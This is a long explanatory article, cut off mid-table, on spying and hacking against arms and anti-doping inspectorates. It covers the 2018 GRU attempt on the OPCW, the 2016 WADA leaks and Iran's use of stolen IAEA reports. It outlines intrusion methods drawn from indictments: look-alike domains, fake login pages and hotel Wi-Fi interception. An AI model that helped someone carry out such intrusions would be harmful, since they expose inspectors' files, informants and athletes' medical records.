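# Espionage and Cyber Operations Against International Verification Bodies

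## What arms inspectors know, and who tries to get it

States that sign an arms control agreement want some assurance that the other parties are keeping it. Few governments will take a rival's word for this, and even fewer will let a rival's officials inspect their factories. For chemical and nuclear weapons, they have compromised by having international organisations, staffed from many countries, do the checking for everyone. The two largest of these verification bodies are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

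A verification body has to learn things states normally keep secret, such as how a plant is laid out, how much material it holds and who works there. It also records what its inspectors suspect. Intelligence services want this information, and some have tried to get it.

### The chemical inspectors

The OPCW began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans the making, holding and use of chemical weapons. The OPCW confirms that members destroy any weapons they own and checks that ordinary chemical plants are not producing new ones. Members declared stockpiles of 72,304 tonnes in all, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student diplomats. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Inspectors still check industry, and made 200 visits to industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's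 *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

Each member first declares which relevant plants it has and what they make or use. In Britain, companies enter their figures in a government database, and the national authority sends them to the OPCW over a dedicated secure link, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A company's figures are therefore held in at least three places before any inspector reads them. Inspectors then visit a selection of sites and compare what they find with what the state declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the other member may never have declared.

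Inspectors may take samples, and those that need fuller analysis than a portable kit allows go to a "designated laboratory", an outside laboratory that the OPCW has tested and accredited. Most of these are national institutes, so the samples leave the OPCW's building for one that belongs to a member state.

The OPCW's current confidentiality policy (2017) sorts the information the organization collects into three classes, according to how much damage disclosure would do. The policy's examples for each class together give a fair inventory of what a chemical weapons inspector knows.

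| Class | Harm if it gets out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to a state, a firm or the treaty | Less sensitive declarations, routine letters, general reports on results |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, anomalies found at a plant, inspection plans and goals, inspectors' travel arrangements |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results, site plans and photographs, process diagrams, customer lists with the quantities sold |

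Much of the information in the bottom row never has to reach The Hague, because the policy allows a plant to keep its diagrams and customer lists on site and show them to inspectors only during the visit. The team takes home mainly the sample results and the report.

Some of the OPCW's holdings do not fit the table well. The organisation is still reconstructing the chemical weapons programme of Syria's fallen Assad government. In March 2026 the Director-General reported that the new authorities had handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, and that his staff had interviewed experts who once worked on the programme. Such records name people who made chemical weapons and people who talked about that work, and some people did both.

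### The nuclear inspectors

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its work includes promoting civil nuclear power and advising on safety as well as inspection. Its inspection work is called safeguards. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and each signs an agreement under which the IAEA checks that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

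Nuclear inspection is a form of auditing. The state hands over design information for each nuclear facility and reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds, in what form and where. Inspectors count, weigh and measure the material and compare the results with the operator's records. Cameras and seals monitor it between visits. How often inspectors come depends on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal is to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly a bomb's worth, within one month. When inspections run normally, the agency's figure for a state's most dangerous material is therefore only weeks old.

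Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to the IAEA's own laboratory near Vienna or to partner laboratories in member states. The analysis detects particles too small to see and shows how enriched their uranium is. A few particles can reveal a place that a state never declared. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over its failure to cooperate in an investigation that began with uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

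The information collected this way is held in Vienna and is known as safeguards information. It includes facility designs, stock figures, sample results and the names of the managers and scientists whom inspectors meet or ask to meet. The agency also holds its own analysis. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), for instance, is the Director General's full assessment, requested by the Board, of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. Such an assessment draws on everything the inspectors have collected. A state under suspicion already knows its own stocks, so it could learn more from the working papers behind the assessment than from any stock figure. It could find out how inspectors view those stocks and which of its explanations they no longer believe.

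### The duty of confidentiality

Both bodies must protect the secrets of the states they inspect. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement commits the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The OPCW's rules are more detailed. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits inspectors to requesting the minimum information they need and staff to seeing only the files their jobs require. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a state 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. If a member alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate.

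Secrecy matters so much because neither body can force its way in. In *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a London defence think tank, points out that the IAEA has neither the mandate nor the capacity to enforce compliance physically. Its inspectors see what a state lets them see. A state that expects its secrets to leak will let them see less, and if it has something to hide, the risk of leaks also gives it a respectable excuse.

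The duty of confidentiality has limits, some of which the drafters intended. The OPCW routinely passes each member's declarations to every other member so that states can be assured of one another's compliance. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the observer may see confidential material. Under the treaty, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its own staff.

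The IAEA's weak point is the passage of information from its inspectors to governments. Dolzikova separates the Secretariat, the technical staff who inspect and analyse, from the Board of Governors, where diplomats from 35 member states take political decisions based on the Secretariat's reports. Those reports are confidential but reach the press almost at once. When the agency circulated one on Iran to its members on Friday 13 November 2026, the Associated Press and Reuters both saw it in time to report on it that day. The Los Angeles Times ran the AP story as *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and CNA ran the Reuters story as *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The coverage gave the size of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (972 pounds, or about 441 kilograms). It also revealed that the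 IAEA did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, so Iran, like any other reader, could learn what the inspectors did not know.

Iran has complained about this for two decades. Its fullest complaint is the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran's ambassador that the agency circulated at Iran's request. He claimed that more than 1,000 users could open Board reports on the IAEA's website for member governments, including people who had left their diplomatic posts. He objected that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material down to the gram, when Iran's agreement provided only for summaries. He also wanted a standing commission, like the OPCW's, to handle confidentiality disputes. Iran is an interested party and the letter gives no source for the number of users, but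 the speed of the press coverage makes his general point hard to dispute.

A leaked Board report is not evidence that the inspection file behind it has leaked too. Journalists get the finished report, which is written for governments and handed to many of them. The raw file (floor plans, operators' records, interview notes) goes to far fewer people.

### Three different operations

Talk of "spying on the inspectors" mixes up three things that differ in who does them, who gains and who gets hurt.

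**An outsider breaks in.** Someone with no right to the material hacks the network or an inspector's laptop, as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to do at the OPCW in April 2018, according to the Dutch government. The intruder's government benefits, especially if the body is investigating it or an ally, because it can follow the case, tamper with it or stop it. The break-in harms the body and any state whose files are on the same servers, even one not involved in the dispute. In his March 2026 statement, the OPCW's Director-General said that staff had blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous Council session. That number means little by itself, since spam filters catch a lot of ordinary junk. He also described one advanced malware campaign, which is stronger evidence of the threat. He did not name an attacker, but he warned that campaigns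 of this type could take full control of the organisation's systems or open its confidential files.

**The inspected party steals the inspectors' files.** The state wants to learn what the inspectors know about it so that it can prepare answers, clean a building before a visit, fit a cover story to the evidence, or work out which of its employees talked. The theft harms any informant the state identifies. It also harms the other parties to the agreement, who keep relying on findings that the inspected state has learned to manipulate and may never discover this.

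An episode in Syria suggests how much can depend on advance knowledge, although it did not involve stolen information. In August 2025 experts from the old regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to keep the cylinders safe where they were and arranged a visit for January 2026. When the team arrived, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The Director-General offered no motive, and the Syrian authorities opened an investigation. People at the base had months in which they could have learned what the inspectors were coming to see.

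**A member state uses the body as a source.** A government with a legitimate role in the organisation uses its diplomats, its nationals on the staff, its laboratories or equipment it has lent to gather intelligence on another state that it could not easily collect alone. In the worst case, this intelligence is a list of targets. The inspected state is harmed first, through the loss of sites and possibly people. The body is harmed next, when that state stops admitting its inspectors. Iran accuses the IAEA of having served Israel in this way, but the evidence is much weaker than for the confirmed precedent, UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq in the 1990s. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications.

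An accusation of this sort can do harm whether or not it is true. Dolzikova worries that the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites will persuade other governments that openness with the IAEA helps an enemy pick targets. Governments also seek such information openly. The Los Angeles Times reported that Iran wrote to the agency in 2026 about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA's work must stay confidential. The offer was not addressed specifically to inspectors, but they are among the few foreigners who have such information.

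One government can run more than one of these operations, and each leaves different evidence. A break-in usually leaves traces on a network. Theft by the inspected party tends to be discovered when the papers turn up in the wrong hands. A diplomat who gives his own intelligence service a report he is entitled to read leaves almost no evidence, because he breaks no rule until he passes it on. Better network security would do a lot to stop hacking but almost nothing to stop this kind of leak.

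### The inspectorate that does not exist yet

There is no AI inspectorate, meaning a body that verifies compliance with rules on advanced artificial intelligence. The idea is usually called "an IAEA for AI", and *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) found that people use the phrase to mean several different things. Most mean an institution that would set safety standards for AI development, monitor whether developers meet them and spread the benefits of the technology. Some want it to track the specialised chips that train and run AI models, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is among those who have pointed to the IAEA as a model.

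The comparison has since become more technical. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme could carry over to AI. Any tool that does will produce a file on whoever is inspected, which in AI would often be a private company with competitors as well as a government with rivals.

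## The Russian attempt to hack the OPCW in The Hague, April 2018

The best-documented attempt to break into a verification body took place over four days in April 2018, when four GRU officers travelled to The Hague and set up equipment in a hotel car park to attack the OPCW's Wi-Fi. Dutch military intelligence, which had been watching them, stopped the operation while the equipment was running and sent them home the same day.

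Almost everything the public knows about the operation comes from two texts that the Dutch and American governments released on 4 October 2018. *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* is the Dutch account, in which the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the head of the military intelligence service, General Onno Eichelsheim, described what their officers saw and what the Russians left behind. The American text is an indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. The two agree on nearly every detail of the days in The Hague, but they are not fully independent, because Dutch prosecutors had sent the Americans information from an official report by the same Dutch service. No court has tested either account, and Russia maintains that the men were on a routine trip.

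The OPCW was then handling two cases that mattered to Moscow. On 4 March 2018, someone had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, blamed Russia, and asked the OPCW to check its analysis. On 7 April, reports emerged of a chemical attack on Douma, a town in Syria, an ally of Russia. The OPCW was due to investigate that as well.

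Russia is a member of the OPCW, as the Australian Foreign Minister (2018) pointed out when condemning the operation. Members routinely receive one another's declarations and some finished reports, so Russia already had legitimate access to a good deal of information. But its membership did not entitle it to the inspectors' working files.

### Four days in The Hague

The four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on Tuesday 10 April. According to the indictment, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were the trained hackers, and Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin were there to support them. All four carried diplomatic passports, and the numbers on Morenets's and Serebriakov's passports were one digit apart. A Russian embassy employee met the group at Schiphol airport and escorted them through customs. The men took rooms in a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters.

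On Wednesday Sotnikov and Minin hired a Citroën C3 until the following Monday and hid the hacking equipment in its boot. Dutch intelligence officers noticed the group the same day. Photographs the Dutch later found on Minin's camera confirmed that the men were studying the OPCW. On Thursday all four checked into a second hotel, also beside the headquarters.

On Friday 13 April they parked the car at the Marriott Hotel, whose car park backs on to the OPCW, with the boot facing the building. Inside, an antenna under a jacket pointed at the headquarters. Wi-Fi signals reach beyond a building's walls, and Eichelsheim said the equipment could get into the OPCW's networks, identify their users and intercept their login details. The men could run it from a laptop in the car or remotely over a mobile connection. They had bought its battery charger in The Hague.

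The equipment was working on Friday afternoon when the Dutch intervened at 16:45. The Russians tried to disable their devices but ran out of time, and they left behind the contents of the boot and Serebriakov's backpack, which held more Wi-Fi equipment. The Dutch also examined several phones, a laptop and the camera, and noted an unusually large amount of cash. The men had been careful to throw away the rubbish from their hotel room elsewhere, but they had kept a taxi receipt from Moscow that proved important.

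The men planned to go on to Switzerland. They had train tickets to Bern for Tuesday 17 April, the day after they were due to return the car, and printed pictures of Russia's diplomatic buildings in Bern and Geneva. Serebriakov's equipment showed that on 9 April, the day before he left Moscow, he had looked up the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss institute that analyses samples for the OPCW and had analysed the Salisbury poison. The Dutch and American governments concluded that the laboratory was the next target.

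The planned Swiss leg of the operation shows how a verification body's secrets spread more clearly than any other detail in the case. The Spiez laboratory is an OPCW partner in Switzerland, which was not a party to the dispute. An intruder who wanted to know what the inspectors had found in Salisbury could target either the OPCW or Spiez, and the GRU evidently meant to try both in a single trip.

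### Phishing first, then a trip

US prosecutors say GRU hackers usually work from Russia before any travel. They research an organisation and its staff, then register web addresses that look like genuine ones. For Westinghouse, the American nuclear power company, they used an address with a "q" in place of the "g". They then send emails that seem to come from a colleague or an IT department, with a link to a false login page that records the password. Westinghouse employees who entered theirs were then sent to the company's real site, so they had no reason to suspect anything.

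The GRU sends a team abroad when hacking from Russia produces no passwords, or when the stolen accounts do not give access to the files it wants. The team attacks the Wi-Fi that the target's staff use, often in a hotel, with remote help from colleagues in Russia. Once the team gets in, it passes the access to others in Russia, who steal the files.

Morenets and Serebriakov had carried out a similar operation in September 2016, when they went to Lausanne during an anti-doping conference as part of a wider GRU campaign that also hit the World Anti-Doping Agency. According to the indictment, they compromised the Wi-Fi of a hotel where delegates were staying and got into the laptop of an official from the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping agency. Their colleagues then used the laptop to enter the agency's network in Canada, where they remained until the agency took it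 offline more than a month later. Early on, the official had noticed an email in his sent folder that he had not written, with a garbled Samsung phone signature.

The Lausanne operation targeted a travelling official on hotel Wi-Fi because this was easier than getting in through the agency's headquarters. Inspectors are vulnerable to the same method because they travel regularly for work.

It would be natural to assume that the GRU followed the same order against the OPCW, and there is some evidence that it did. On the day of the Dutch announcement, the UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement* added several remote attempts, all by teams working from inside Russia, to what the Dutch had described. A companion press release, the UK Government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, gave the British cyber security centre's view that the GRU was "almost certainly" behind each one. Together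 with the Hague operation, they make up this sequence:

| 2018 | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| March, soon after the poisoning | British Foreign Office | Phishing email |
| April | The British defence ministry's science laboratory | Remote attempt |
| April | OPCW | Remote attempt |
| 10–13 April | OPCW | Travelling team, Wi-Fi |
| 17 April (planned) | Spiez laboratory | Travelling team |
| May | OPCW staff | Phishing emails posing as the Swiss federal authorities |

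Each target had a role in the response to the Salisbury poisoning. The Foreign Office made Britain's case against Russia, the defence laboratory did the first analysis, the OPCW checked it, and Spiez did some of the checking. The May emails fit this pattern. British officials thought they went to OPCW employees who were due at a conference in Spiez, to whom a message from the Swiss authorities would have looked ordinary.

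There is weaker evidence that the team went to The Hague *because* the phishing had failed. PoliticsHome's *Russian spies tried to hack chemical weapons lab investigating Salisbury attack* reported this at the time without naming a source. The indictment describes this sequence as the GRU's general practice, but its account of the OPCW operation covers only the trip. The British statement doesn't say which day in April the remote attempt took place. It also attributes the remote attempts to Sandworm, a GRU hacking group separate from the unit it says was behind the Hague team. It's therefore possible that two parts of the GRU were after the same files at about the same time, with or without coordinating.

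Whichever came first, being caught in April did not end the effort. Within weeks the GRU had gone back to sending emails.

### How the Dutch caught them

Eichelsheim gave two reasons for the success. His service continuously monitors the activities of foreign states, and this routine work brought the four men to its attention on 11 April. A partner service then supplied intelligence that helped the Dutch recognise that the men were doing reconnaissance for a close-access operation involving a particular kind of equipment. By 12 April the Dutch had established that the OPCW was the target.

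He did not name the partner. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's summary, *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, credits the Dutch civilian intelligence service and "United Kingdom counterparts" with support. A British service is therefore the obvious candidate, though neither government has said that the tip came from Britain.

The Dutch knew the target but waited until the equipment was running before they stopped the men. If they had acted on Wednesday, they would have had four Russians with diplomatic passports and a hired Citroën. By Friday afternoon, they had the men's devices and an antenna aimed at the OPCW. Waiting let the equipment operate for part of an afternoon, when it posed what Eichelsheim called a direct threat to the OPCW's networks. He did not explain the timing, so the idea that the Dutch accepted this risk to gather evidence is an inference.

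The official accounts give no indication that the OPCW noticed the attempt on its own. On 4 October, the OPCW (2018) reported that Dutch officials had briefed its Director-General that day, nearly six months after the event. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had only taken office in July. When he thanked the Dutch at the Executive Council five days later, he did not say whether they had warned his predecessor in April. If they had not, the organisation spent the summer defending itself without knowing that a foreign intelligence service had tried to hack it from a car parked outside.

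### How the Dutch tied the men to a unit

The Dutch identified the men's unit from phone logs and a taxi receipt. The logs showed that some of the phones were first switched on in Moscow on 9 April, when they connected to the mast nearest to 20 Komsomolsky Prospekt, the address of a GRU barracks and of unit 26165, a hacking unit. A mast serves everyone in the neighbourhood, so this alone would not prove much. But Morenets was also carrying the receipt for a taxi from Nesvizhsky Pereulok to the airport on the morning of 10 April. That street runs behind the barracks, which has a back entrance there.

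American prosecutors had recently charged officers of the same unit with hacking the Democratic Party in 2016. Security companies knew the unit's work under names such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, and on the morning of the Dutch announcement Britain publicly attributed the activity under both names to the GRU.

Serebriakov's laptop and equipment linked him to earlier operations. The laptop held a photograph of him with a Russian athlete at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. According to the indictment, at least one of his devices had connected to the Wi-Fi of the two Lausanne hotels where he and Morenets stayed during the anti-doping conference. The Wi-Fi connection seems to me the strongest attribution evidence, because it matches a separate crime in another country. The indictment dates the Lausanne break-in to 19 September in one paragraph and 20 to 22 September in another. The Canadian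 agency had taken its network offline in October 2016, eighteen months before the Dutch opened the car boot, and Canadian police ran their own investigation.

The log on Serebriakov's laptop also placed it in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, in a district that houses many of the Malaysian offices involved in investigating flight MH17. That Malaysia Airlines plane was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. According to the British statement, the GRU operation in Malaysia targeted the attorney general's office and the police. The log shows only where the laptop was, and the claim about the targets depends on intelligence that Britain has not published.

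Other governments backed the attribution. The Government of Canada's *Canada identifies malicious cyber-activity by Russia* (2018) expressed "high confidence" that the GRU was behind the attempt on the OPCW. Such statements add limited support, since these allies share intelligence and may all have relied on the same Dutch evidence. Still, the documents and devices leave little doubt about who the men were. Contesting the case would require arguing that the Dutch planted the receipt, the logs and the equipment, and that the planted logs happened to fit a Canadian investigation.

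### Whether anyone got in

Bijleveld said that her service had prevented the hacking of OPCW systems. OPCW chief Arias was more careful, telling the Council in October that his staff had found "no evidence of information compromise" as a result of the activities the Dutch had observed, a finding limited to the car park operation.

In the same statement he told members that the organisation knew of other attempts to get into its systems with malicious software, and he promised them a report. In July, three months before the public knew about the car, his predecessor had told the OPCW's Council that such attacks had become significantly more frequent and sophisticated over several months. In its October press statement, the OPCW dated the rise to early 2018. It did not disclose in any of these statements whether any of the attempts had worked.

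The public record does not settle whether the GRU, or anyone else, reached the OPCW's systems before or after April 2018. The British listed the remote operations only as attempts. Finding no traces of a breach is also limited reassurance, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks much like the employee who owns it. The OPCW has remained a target, and in March 2026, nearly eight years after the Hague operation, the Director-General reported an advanced malware campaign.

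The operation's purpose is also uncertain. Bijleveld said it aimed to undermine the OPCW. A senior British government source told PoliticsHome that the men were almost certainly trying to disrupt the Salisbury investigation, but conceded that their full intent was hard to know because the operation had failed. Based on the GRU's record, the source thought the motive could well have been to discredit the investigators.

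The timing is some evidence against the idea that the men meant to disrupt the Salisbury investigation. According to the indictment, the OPCW sent out statements on that investigation on about 11 and 12 April, before the men had switched on any equipment. They were probably too late to change its findings, but they could still have read the file behind them or looked for something embarrassing in it. They could also have disrupted the work on Douma, which had barely begun. A wish to know what the inspectors knew would explain the trip just as well, and stolen logins would have served any of these aims.

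### Expulsion, denial and publicity

The Dutch escorted the four men out of the country on the day they caught them. Neither Bijleveld nor Eichelsheim explained in their prepared remarks why the men were not arrested and tried, but some reasons are fairly easy to guess. The men had diplomatic passports. These do not by themselves give immunity from prosecution, which belongs mainly to diplomats the host country has accepted, but they would have guaranteed a legal and diplomatic fight. Dutch intelligence officers, who ran the operation against the men, also have no powers of criminal investigation. Eichelsheim described their job as preventing such operations from succeeding. A trial would have meant explaining in open court how his officers found the men and which partner had helped.

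What the Dutch gave up was a verdict. What they kept was the equipment, which was probably worth more to them.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, responded on 8 October that there was nothing secret about the visit, RFE/RL reported. He said the Russian "specialists" had not hidden from anyone at the airport, at the hotel or when they went to the embassy. According to Lavrov, the Dutch detained them without explanation, refused to let them contact the embassy and then asked them to leave, and it had all looked like a misunderstanding. He also said Moscow had received no Dutch complaint, according to Reuters' *Lavrov says Russians accused of spying in Netherlands were on 'routine' trip* (2018). Dutch News' *Russian foreign minister says suspected hackers were on ‘routine trip’* (2018) reported that his ministry also summoned the Dutch ambassador.

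Some of this is compatible with the Dutch account. The men arrived openly, with an embassy escort, and a government that expels spies quietly may well not lodge a formal complaint. But an open arrival does not explain an antenna under a jacket, pointed at the headquarters of an organisation investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer.

In August the US Justice Department, which was building its own case against GRU hackers, asked the Netherlands for legal assistance. Dutch prosecutors sent it the information from the intelligence service's report, which named the four men and described what they had done. Bijleveld said her government disclosed the operation on 4 October because the Americans were announcing charges that day and the details would have come out anyway. She also hoped that exposing the GRU's methods would make them harder to use again. The British and Dutch prime ministers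 condemned the operation in the UK Government's *Joint statement from Prime Minister May and Prime Minister Rutte* (2018), and the Dutch summoned the Russian ambassador.

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* set out the charges against seven men: the four from The Hague and three who had worked from Russia. All seven face counts of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The last two carry maximum sentences of 20 years. Five of the men, including Morenets and Serebriakov, also face counts of identity theft. No count concerns the OPCW alone, and the Hague trip is one episode in a conspiracy whose main victims were anti-doping agencies and Westinghouse. The department noted that the defendants are presumed innocent. All seven live in Russia, so a trial looks unlikely unless one of them travels to a country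 that will extradite him.

European sanctions came in two stages. *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reported that EU foreign ministers approved a new sanctions framework within days of the announcement. That framework covered the use of chemical weapons, not hacking. In July 2020 the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyber-attacks and listed all four men for the attempt on the OPCW. The sanctions froze any assets they had in the EU and barred them from entering it.

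Being exposed does not seem to have ruined Serebriakov's career. In 2023 Andy Greenberg reported in Wired, citing an unnamed Western intelligence source, that Serebriakov had become the head of Sandworm, the group Britain blamed for the remote attempts of spring 2018. Russia has not confirmed this.

The OPCW asked its members for more money in its 2019 budget, which covered cybersecurity, physical security and business continuity and included a special fund for security software and services, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2018). Members approved the budget by 99 votes to 27 (British ministerial statement, republished on Parallel Parliament, 2018). The 2.4 per cent increase was to pay for better cybersecurity and for part of the OPCW's new work of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. At the same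 conference, members separately rejected an attempt by Russia, Iran, China and Syria to reverse the decision that had authorised this work. Because the budget was a single package, a government that voted against it to keep funds from the new work was also voting against better protection for the OPCW's computers.

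## What governments have done with stolen inspection files

Dutch officers stopped the GRU in The Hague before it became clear why the Russians wanted the OPCW's files. In two other cases, governments reportedly obtained inspectors' files, and there is evidence of how they used them. Russian officers published the files to make the inspectors look corrupt, while Iranian officials kept the files they obtained secret and used them to prepare their story before the inspectors arrived.

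### Discrediting the inspectors: the anti-doping files of 2016

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), based in Montreal, monitors athletes instead of weapons, but it works similarly to the OPCW and the IAEA. Governments and sports bodies fund it jointly, and it applies one code in every country. Its central database, ADAMS, held drug-test results and location information for nearly 30,000 athletes. It also recorded "therapeutic use exemptions", which allow an athlete to take a banned substance for a medical condition.

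On 18 July 2016 an investigator appointed by WADA reported that the Russian state had systematically subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's executive committee recommended that the Olympic authorities refuse entries from Russian teams for that summer's Games in Rio de Janeiro, and sports officials eventually barred 111 Russian athletes.

The account of what the GRU did next comes from the indictment in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, which also covers the trip to The Hague. Someone started scanning WADA's network for weak points on the day the investigator's report came out. In early August the hackers registered web addresses almost identical to WADA's own. One had a "w" in place of the "m", and another had "rn", which looks like an "m" in many typefaces.

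On 4 August the hackers posed as WADA's chief technology officer and emailed eleven employees a link, asking them to confirm their accounts. About four clicked it, and the hackers used the stolen passwords to enter their accounts. Five days later an email from a supposed IT manager asked staff to update their Cisco software, and at least one person typed in a password.

The hackers got into ADAMS through an operation in Rio. Aleksei Morenets went there in July, before the Games, and returned with Evgenii Serebriakov from 13 to 19 August. A colleague working remotely researched a hotel chain that was housing Olympic officials, the Wi-Fi routers in some of its hotels, and ways to break into those routers. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two men left Brazil, an anti-doping official from the International Olympic Committee logged in to ADAMS. The hackers captured that login and a second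 one the official had only for the Rio Games. They used both to enter the database, and exported data in bulk from WADA's networks on 29 August and 6 September.

The stolen logins gave the hackers access only to the records that official was entitled to see, a small part of the 30,000 in the database. The US Anti-Doping Agency was also only partly breached. On 6 September, the hackers stole a login from one of its officials, who had also been working over hotel Wi-Fi in Rio. They tried it on 33 of the agency's systems over the following week and failed each time. But the official's mailbox contained more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results and medications.

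Later in September the two men carried out the hotel Wi-Fi operation in Lausanne that gave the GRU access to Canada's anti-doping agency. The strange email that the Canadian official found in his sent folder was the hackers' attempt to use his name to reach the chief medical officer of another international sports body. It seemed to contain a malicious link.

On 12 September 2016 the stolen records began to appear on a website run by the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", supposedly a group of activist hackers. US prosecutors say that the GRU was behind the group, and that a second GRU unit managed at least some of its accounts and websites. The first release concentrated on American athletes, and later ones extended to nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. The site sorted athletes by nationality and sport and published diagnoses such as "drug addiction" and "diabetes insipidus" beside their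 names.

An exemption permits an athlete to use a banned substance, but the group claimed to have proof that American athletes were doping. Many of the WADA documents it published also differed from the originals. The indictment gives no example of an altered page, so it is hard to judge how extensive the changes were. Even small changes would have put WADA in an awkward position, because the obvious way to expose them was to publish the originals, which were athletes' medical records.

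To get press coverage, the hackers sent Twitter messages to about 116 reporters and exchanged emails with about 70. They asked only that stories name the group and that the reporters send back a link. One reporter tried to arrange first refusal on future leaks and suggested search terms for the stolen files.

According to the indictment, the aim was to undermine, retaliate against and delegitimise the anti-doping officials who had exposed Russian doping, and to damage clean athletes' reputations by falsely claiming that they cheated. Consistent with this, the group's posts accused WADA's leaders of following an "Anglo-Saxon political agenda". Russian officials were similarly blaming the scandal on politics. A grand jury, which hears only the prosecution's side, returned the charges on 3 October 2018, and the court issued arrest warrants for all seven defendants, according to the FBI's *GRU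 Hacking to Undermine Anti-Doping Efforts*.

The campaign probably did not change any decision about Russia. The international athletics federation had suspended its Russian member in November 2015, and the suspension was still in force when the grand jury returned its charges. The campaign certainly harmed the athletes, most of whom had no part in the dispute. They had given WADA their medical details because the rules required it.

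The GRU also took material that would have been useful even if it was never published. From December 2016 to early January 2017, the hackers had access to a computer belonging to the head of anti-doping at FIFA, football's governing body. They downloaded more than 100 documents connected with the Russian investigation, including supporting evidence. In January they were reading keystrokes and monitoring Skype at the athletics federation, three weeks before it was due to make a recommendation on readmitting Russia. They published some of the files from both bodies that summer. For months before that, the GRU could have known what evidence the investigators held. Iran is accused of using stolen files to prepare its defence, but prosecutors do not allege that Russia did so.

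### Preparing answers: the IAEA reports of 2004–2006

*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, Wall Street Journal, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials made notes on the reports and discussed ways to respond to the agency's investigations, including falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

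Israel published a set of the underlying papers a few days later. One was a 2004 intelligence memo that forwarded 27 pages of classified IAEA documents to help officials prepare for an inspection of the Arak heavy-water reactor, according to the South China Morning Post's *Israel accuses Iran of using stolen classified UN nuclear watchdog documents*. This type of reactor produces plutonium as a by-product. The memo described the documents as "obtained using intelligence methods". A second memo, from 2006, contained a translation of a "highly confidential agency report" about "green salt", the nickname of a uranium compound. The United States had used the same phrase for an alleged Iranian project that linked uranium work to explosives and missile design.

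The best-documented cover story concerns a uranium mine and processing plant at Gchine, in southern Iran. Albright and Burkhard (2022) reconstructed it in *Gchine Coverup Part 3* for the Institute for Science and International Security, a non-proliferation think tank in Washington. On their account, Iran's defence ministry built the mine to supply a secret nuclear weapons programme, the Amad Plan. A company called Kimia Maadan did the early design and construction work. In 2003 Iran began to transfer the site to its civilian atomic energy organisation, and in May 2004 it declared the mine to the IAEA for the first time.

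The company was a problem for this story because it had dissolved in December 2001, before the mine was finished. If inspectors found out, they would ask who had been building the mine since. Around September 2004 a Revolutionary Guards general warned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the Amad Plan, to expect questions about Gchine and ordered him to come up with a "comprehensive scheme". In handwritten notes among the papers Israel released, an official asked for a later liquidation date and added, "we must hurry".

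| | According to the archive papers | What Iran told the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who was in charge of building the mine | Defence ministry | Civilian atomic energy organisation |
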